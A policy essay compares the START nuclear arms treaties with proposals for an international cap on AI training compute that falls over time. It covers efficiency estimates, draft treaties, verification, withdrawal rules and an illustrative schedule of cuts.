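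The earlier failure of START II also suggests that low numbers were not the main obstacle. It would have let each side keep up to 3,500 warheads, but disputes over missile defence blocked it. Negotiators could have tried to limit the weapons that New START left out. Brookings proposed that each country reduce its whole stockpile, including stored and tactical warheads, to between 2,000 and 2,500, while the United States and Russia asked Britain, France and China not to increase their forces.

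Lower totals made existing disputes harder to set aside, but they did not make an agreement at 1,000 warheads impossible. Russia's dislike of American missile defences and its reduced interest in cuts better explain why it refused in 2013. The war in Ukraine and China's build-up better explain the lack of an agreement since 2022.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. They also repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'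 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control. The omission may signal a shift, but China may not have dropped the demand. That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. "It's a hard thing to do for me," he said. Such a cut would still leave the United States with about 3,000 warheads, roughly five times as many as China has now.

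The United States and China last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue those talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. This year officials from the two countries have met quietly to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, told AP that the Shenzhen meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks on reductions.

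## Why would a cap on AI training compute have to fall, and who has proposed one?

A cap on training compute would have to fall because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Since 2023 several authors have proposed caps that could be lowered for this reason, most starting at 10^24 FLOP. All the proposals leave the reductions to later reviews or to an agency, rather than setting a timetable as START I did.

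### How fast the cap would have to fall

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example using the H100, a common AI chip. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. A cap set just low enough to rule out the model in 2022 would easily have allowed it two years later.

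Suppose efficiency doubles every *d* months, and the cap starts at *C0*. To hold capability at the level the cap first allowed, governments would have to lower it after *t* months to

*C*(*t*) = *C0* × 2^(−*t*/*d*)

A 2024 estimate of tripling every year means doubling roughly every eight months, while a newer estimate of sixfold a year means doubling about every 4.6 months. The table applies both estimates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP.

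| Months after the start | Cap if efficiency doubles every 8 months | Cap if efficiency rises sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 12 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 36 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 84 | 6.9 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^18 |

Governments would probably lower the cap in steps, and capability would rise between them. A useful measure of the rise is effective compute, the amount of compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with the original methods. If effective compute doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*d*) over *n* months. With *d* = 8, it would rise eightfold between steps 24 months apart, and about 23-fold between steps 36 months apart, the time START I allowed before its first ceiling. If it grew sixfold a year instead, it would rise 36-fold and 216-fold over the same intervals.

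Governments could prevent this by setting each step at the level needed when the interval ends. For a 24-month interval with *d* = 8, they would cut the cap to an eighth on the first day, which would at first hold developers below the capability that governments were willing to allow.

A schedule can also fail because it rests on a wrong estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If governments assumed that efficiency doubled every eight months and it actually doubled every 4.6, then after two years they would have cut the cap eightfold while efficiency had risen 36-fold. Effective compute would be 4.5 times what they intended.

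### How good are the estimates?

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the training methods and data. The estimate of *k* came from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, only the amount of compute varied. The average *k* was 0.168, and among the most capable models *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

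This result depends heavily on *k*. Two of the Llama families imply gains of four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, a cap would have to fall by more than 98 percent in its first year.

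All of these estimates come from years when developers were also greatly increasing their compute, and some of the efficiency gains may have depended on that increase. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measured between 2017 and 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a technique that saves about 10 percent in a run of 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A falling cap would shrink the permitted runs, so developers would lose some of these benefits. The formula may therefore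 give steeper cuts than are needed.

Small experiments support this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, doubling roughly every 13 months. They tested the models on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence about more advanced abilities.

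A cap would not stop the research, though. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have made half of them under a cap of either eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

### The jump in pretraining in 2026

Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). In an analysis for the evaluator METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year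 from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

That doesn't mean *d* is now a seventh of what it was, because the record shows only loss by date, and loss falls with larger training runs and better data as well as with better methods. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI fixed its problems with scaling up pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then ran several larger training runs. If so, part of the acceleration is a one-time catch-up. But according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki also expects that AI could help bring a burst of advances in training algorithms as early as 2027, so a timetable fixed today could quickly become too slow.

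The record also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for pacing AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as a commitment by each company not to pass a common limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would not need to be tightened as pretraining became more efficient, because better methods would bring a developer to the limit sooner. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) for this reason calls loss "directionally much better than just compute". Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science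 officer, sees drawbacks, including that companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

### The proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early and prominent call for a falling cap in *Time* magazine in March 2023. He wanted a worldwide ceiling on the computing power used to train any AI system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would fall over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. He did not specify a starting level or a schedule.

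That October, *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper, recommended a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Miotti (2023) used the same figure in a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. States would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and require developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP to show that they were following safety rules. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and Miotti expects in the treaty's summary that they will need to lower it. The article on revisions sets no amount or date for any cut and no voting rule. A future international agency would take over adjusting the cap, and could lift it if it found compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built safely.

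MIRI's own more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23. Post-training normally means the stages after pretraining, but the draft also includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. Without this lower limit, a developer could add up to 10^24 FLOP of training to one of today's best models. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

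The director-general of the draft's technical body could change these limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could end an emergency cut by vetoing its extension.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version that accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same limits and thirty-day power but a different council. Its 15 members would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting would decide. Majority voting makes a lower cap easier to keep, but the United States and China could both be outvoted, which neither is likely to accept.

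| | Starting limit | How it could be lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | None given | Not specified |
| Miotti | 10^24 FLOP | Review at least once a year, later by an agency |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | By the director-general for 30 days, then with American and Chinese approval |
| *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | By the director-general for 30 days, then by consensus or a majority of the council |

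Yudkowsky wanted the cap to be lowered routinely. Miotti's draft sets dates for reviews but not for cuts, and the limits in both MIRI drafts stay fixed until someone uses the power to change them.

The European Union's AI Act already sets a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission can amend as algorithms and hardware improve. Developers that cross it may continue training, so it is not a cap, but they take on duties such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

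Proposals that name the same number of FLOP may set different limits because they count operations differently. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count 16-bit equivalents or the total number of operations, whichever is higher. Developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer, and Miotti's draft does not explain how to convert those operations to 32-bit ones.

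### Is compute the right thing to limit?

A treaty would limit compute because developers can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts. They can measure a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Governments are worried about what a model can do, so critics can fairly ask why a treaty shouldn't limit capabilities instead, and MIRI agrees that this would be better in principle.

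Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, so MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is a guess, and a deliberately low one. A run of that size would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much compute. People could keep using existing models, but the cap would still be hard to win support for, since it is a tenth of the level at which the EU's extra duties begin.

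A cap that started low enough could stay fixed for a while without letting anyone train a model better than those already in use. Suppose the best existing model had used 100 times as much compute as the cap allows. If efficiency doubled every eight months, it would take about 53 months before a new model trained at the cap could match it. If it rose sixfold a year, it would take about 31 months.

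The growth of reinforcement learning is a stronger objection to limiting pretraining than to limiting all training compute. The MIRI drafts count reinforcement learning as training, so a developer could not escape the limits by moving its compute to that stage. They do not limit inference, the compute used to run a finished model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and inference. Barnett replies that if a model needs a lot of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. If it needs only a little, governments would have to monitor inference too, which would be much harder.

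Developers might also evade a cap by spreading one training run over many small clusters. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their permitted size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic. Each measure makes the system more intrusive. A skilled adversary might also disguise the traffic.

Rising efficiency creates the same problem even without distributed training. MIRI's drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. MIRI calculates that such a cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that somebody might notice. After a year in which efficiency rose sixfold, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about four months. To keep the time at 730 days, governments would have to lower the permitted cluster to fewer than three chips after that year, and to less than half a chip after a second year of the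 same progress. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or more efficient to train, rather than rely on lowering the cap. They would also allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to use only approved methods. They point out that progress is not always gradual. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as two years of ordinary progress would have at the older rate. They propose to enforce the ban through interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, and argue that this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett warns that this would work far less well once AI systems can do the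 research themselves.

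## What does the START record suggest for a falling compute cap?

START I is the most useful precedent for a falling compute cap, because governments ratified a series of dated cuts at once. The later treaties are mostly warnings, because each new ceiling needed a new treaty and the last, New START, expired without a replacement. None of the treaties had to restrain a growing and profitable industry, as a compute cap would.

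### Who should be able to lower the cap?

START I dates from 1991, SORT from 2002 and New START from 2010. A compute cap would need more frequent steps. New START took about 22 months from the announcement of talks to entry into force. Over 22 months, effective compute under an unchanged cap would rise nearly sevenfold if training efficiency doubled every eight months, and about 27-fold if efficiency rose sixfold a year.

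Setting the dates of the cuts in advance avoids this delay. But START I's negotiators could set limits years ahead because a warhead in 2001 was about as destructive as one in 1991. A timetable for compute would depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress, and current estimates of that progress differ too much for any forecast to be trusted for long.

The governments could instead revise the cap by consensus as they went along, but one government could apparently block the updates. The START commissions worked by consensus, and they could adjust procedures but not ceilings. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the START treaties with four other security arrangements, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use technology, where Russia faces accusations of blocking updates to the control lists. A compute cap would need similar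 regular technical updates to a list of limits. The paper concludes that an AI agreement may need a structure that can adapt quickly, with technical experts inside it.

An agency could change limits faster. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites Heim and Koessler's recommendation to revise compute thresholds as often as "every couple of months". No START body had the power to revise limits this way. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give that power to the agency's head, but a cut would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

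*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests tying the cap to a measurement. Regulators could adjust the cap whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This would leave less to argue about, though developers would have a reason to hide their most efficient methods from the testers.

Dated steps with a measured correction look like the best combination. Legislatures could approve the steps and the correction rule together, much as the US Senate's 2010 consent to New START covered the treaty's 2021 extension. The precedent is only partial, because the extension left the ceilings unchanged.

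The starting level may matter more than the steps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a strict cap. Those caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. At the two rates of progress above, a cap starting at the top of that range would take between four and seven years of cuts to reach the bottom.

### What would count as removal?

START limited objects, while a compute cap limits an activity, so a country could comply without giving up any chips, and its data centres could go on running existing models. At the speed per chip that MIRI assumes, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours, whereas putting warheads back on submarine missiles takes months.

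New START guarded against a rapid build-up by capping launchers as well as warheads. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on chips, but Scher and colleagues would count and monitor chips without capping the total. START I presumed that every silo held a missile. Their draft has a similar rule, under which a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. The owner could not salvage or resell the parts without permission. Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities, and would update its register of them at least every 90 days.

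*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why the total matters. In its model, two countries pause AI development, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that is six months behind and cheats would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. The other country then has less time to respond, so it must spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In the paper's main example, after 18.9 months, enough monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is more general. It suggests that a training cap would last longer if governments also slowed the growth of the chip stock.

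Barnett describes a last resort in which states switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. The states would lose the income from running models, and could quickly switch the chips back on. This would resemble the bolted covers on the Trident tubes, which reassured Russia only as long as its inspectors could check them.

Some losses would be permanent. Barnett rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The files of a top open model take up about one terabyte, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. The START treaties did not limit stored warheads, partly because they were hard to verify, but warheads, unlike model files, could not be copied.

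### Can inspectors check a falling cap?

Baker (2023) reviews non-proliferation agreements, US-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, and is fairly optimistic. The strongest verification system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure, although it has faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Inspectors concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb.

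Baker concludes that states could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI training to a level they have managed before, if they prepare. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secret data or software. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with powers to close its gaps later. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of strategic ones. This history is a reason to begin inspections while the cap is still high.

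The technology is less advanced than Baker's conclusion might suggest. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
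- national intelligence

They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. For now, states could probably get around the first three. The other three are available sooner, but it is uncertain how well they would work.

Their study also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At MIRI's estimated speed, 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is already below that, and each cut would move it further from the cases they studied. START's inspectors did not have this problem, because reducing the number of missiles did not make each one harder to find.

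### Payments and concessions

Ukraine could enforce its fuel deal only until its last warheads were gone. A compute cap would work better if it gave countries a continuing benefit. Wasil and colleagues note that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons support peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry, and suggest that an AI agreement could share safe AI applications. A country that stopped admitting inspectors could then lose access to those applications.

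Compensating AI developers for lost growth would cost far more than dismantling Soviet weapons, which had no commercial use and for which Congress provided around $400 million in most years. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher (2025) compared AI with the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned to protect the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while the chip designer Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. These figures overstate the gap because the first is the size of a market and the second is the value of a company's shares. Scher guessed that the AI industry was something like thirty times larger than the chemical industry. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the losses by leaving chips in private hands and letting their owners run existing models.

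Concessions to domestic opponents could weaken a compute cap more than they weakened New START. Obama won votes for New START by promising to rebuild the weapons complex, which did not allow the United States any more deployed warheads. Opponents of a compute cap might ask for public money for AI research, which could lead to better algorithms that let developers do more under the cap. They might also ask for a guarantee that the treaty would never restrict running finished models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that extra computation while a model is running can make it more capable without further training. It adds that developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, or adapt an existing model for typically less than 1 percent of its original training compute.

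Exemptions carry a similar risk. Scher and colleagues would let the agency approve runs above the cap for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. New START counted each bomber as one warhead. That rule began as a practical solution, but it left hundreds of weapons outside the total. An exemption for medical AI might grow in the same way, because developers would have a strong incentive to describe a general model as a medical one.

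### What should happen when talks fail?

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys past treaties, including START, and finds that none set out conditions under which the limits would end because they had served their purpose. For a compute cap, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

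A government could also withdraw after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The worry is that a country outside the agreement might build one and catch up while the members were still bound.

Finke assumes that the cap would rise in stages, but it has to fall if governments want to hold capability down. Doing nothing is then no longer neutral, and there are three possible defaults.

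One possibility is that no cap applies once the agreement's term ends, as happened when New START expired. A government that wants to escape the limit then only has to wait. Finke notes that developers who expected a fixed term to end without renewal could use its last months to prepare for a rapid expansion.

Under the second, the last cap stays in force. It would still loosen as effective compute rose perhaps three- to sixfold a year, but there would be no sudden release.

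The third default is that the cap keeps falling. This would come closest to holding capability steady, but a government that disliked the cuts could stop them only by leaving the agreement. None of the START treaties had such a rule, and a legislature seems very unlikely to accept an open-ended series of cuts on those terms.

The second default seems the most workable. Scher and colleagues propose something close to it, an agreement with no end date that requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. They would also make a departing state surrender or disable its large clusters under supervision, a condition they could not find in earlier treaties. A government determined to leave would probably refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons.

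### Is the comparison misleading?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy argue that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people consider and show what would not work.

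That is a fair defence of using START mainly as a source of warnings. It gives less support to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which was published after New START had expired and calls nuclear policy a "satisfactory template" for controlling military AI.

The role of private companies is a particularly serious difference between nuclear arms and AI. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that governments develop and guard nuclear weapons themselves, while companies lead in AI. The experts who advise on AI safety are also closer to commercial interests than nuclear scientists in government programs were. A government that signed a compute cap would have to impose it on companies with money to lobby against each reduction.

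START mostly cut forces that were getting old and costing money, and SORT was easy to agree because both governments already planned to go lower. A falling compute cap would also conflict with AI developers' plans to train larger models, so each cut in the cap would make the treaty deeper, in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, and would need stronger enforcement.

Scher mentions one difference between nuclear weapons and AI that could make a compute cap easier to keep. Nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligent AI that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it too. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat. However, Scher acknowledges that AI is not yet widely seen as dangerous, so few governments are likely to think this way now.

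### An illustrative schedule

The following schedule is illustrative. It assumes efficiency quadruples every year, between the threefold and sixfold estimates, so the cap halves every six months. It starts at 10^25 FLOP to give inspectors time to set up before the limits get tight. The last column applies MIRI's estimate for the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s.

| Date | Cap (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach the cap |
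|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10^25 | 20 years |
| 1 July 2028 | 5 × 10^24 | 10 years |
| 1 January 2029 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 July 2029 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 1 January 2030 | 6.3 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 1 July 2030 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7.5 months |
| 1 January 2031 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Just under 4 months |

Under the revision rule, a joint technical body measures before each step how much less compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency has more than doubled in six months, the next cut is deeper by the same proportion, but never takes the cap below a quarter of its previous level. If efficiency has risen more slowly, the cut is smaller. The correction takes effect unless both governments cancel it. Both governments must agree to a deeper cut or any increase in the cap.

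If the governments have not agreed on a new schedule by 1 January 2031, the last cap and the inspections continue with no end date. Either government can leave the agreement on 12 months' notice.

Under this design, the legislatures would approve the corrections in advance, which would avoid one of START II's problems. When the presidents moved that treaty's deadlines in 1997, the change needed new approval from the US Senate and never got it. Slow ratification also postponed the cuts under START I, and calendar dates would prevent that here. But a country that ratified in late 2029 would immediately face a cap of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would give opponents a good argument for voting no.

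A compute cap would still face START II's other problems. Russia's parliament tied the treaty to a dispute over missile defence, and either side could tie a compute cap to export controls or to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Equal limits might also look one-sided, as START II did to Russia. American developers are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, by the estimate Finke uses. Under a cap, American developers could keep using the stronger models they had already trained, while Chinese developers would lose their main way of catching up. Similarly, according to one study in Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China would probably want shared access to American models or chips in return for accepting a cap.

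The schedule would do better than New START in two situations. New START had no interim ceiling in force when Russia's warhead total rose in 2016, but the schedule would set each side a limit at every date. New START's ceilings also lapsed in 2026, when President Trump left Putin's offer unanswered. Under this default, they would have stayed in force until one government gave notice.

A falling compute cap would do no better if a government suspended its participation without withdrawing, as Russia did with New START in 2023. The other government could respond only by ending its own compliance, and large data centres could then exceed the cap within hours. The risk would also grow over time. In Gan's example with cheaper monitoring, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 31.8 months. On this schedule, that would be August 2030, before the last cut.
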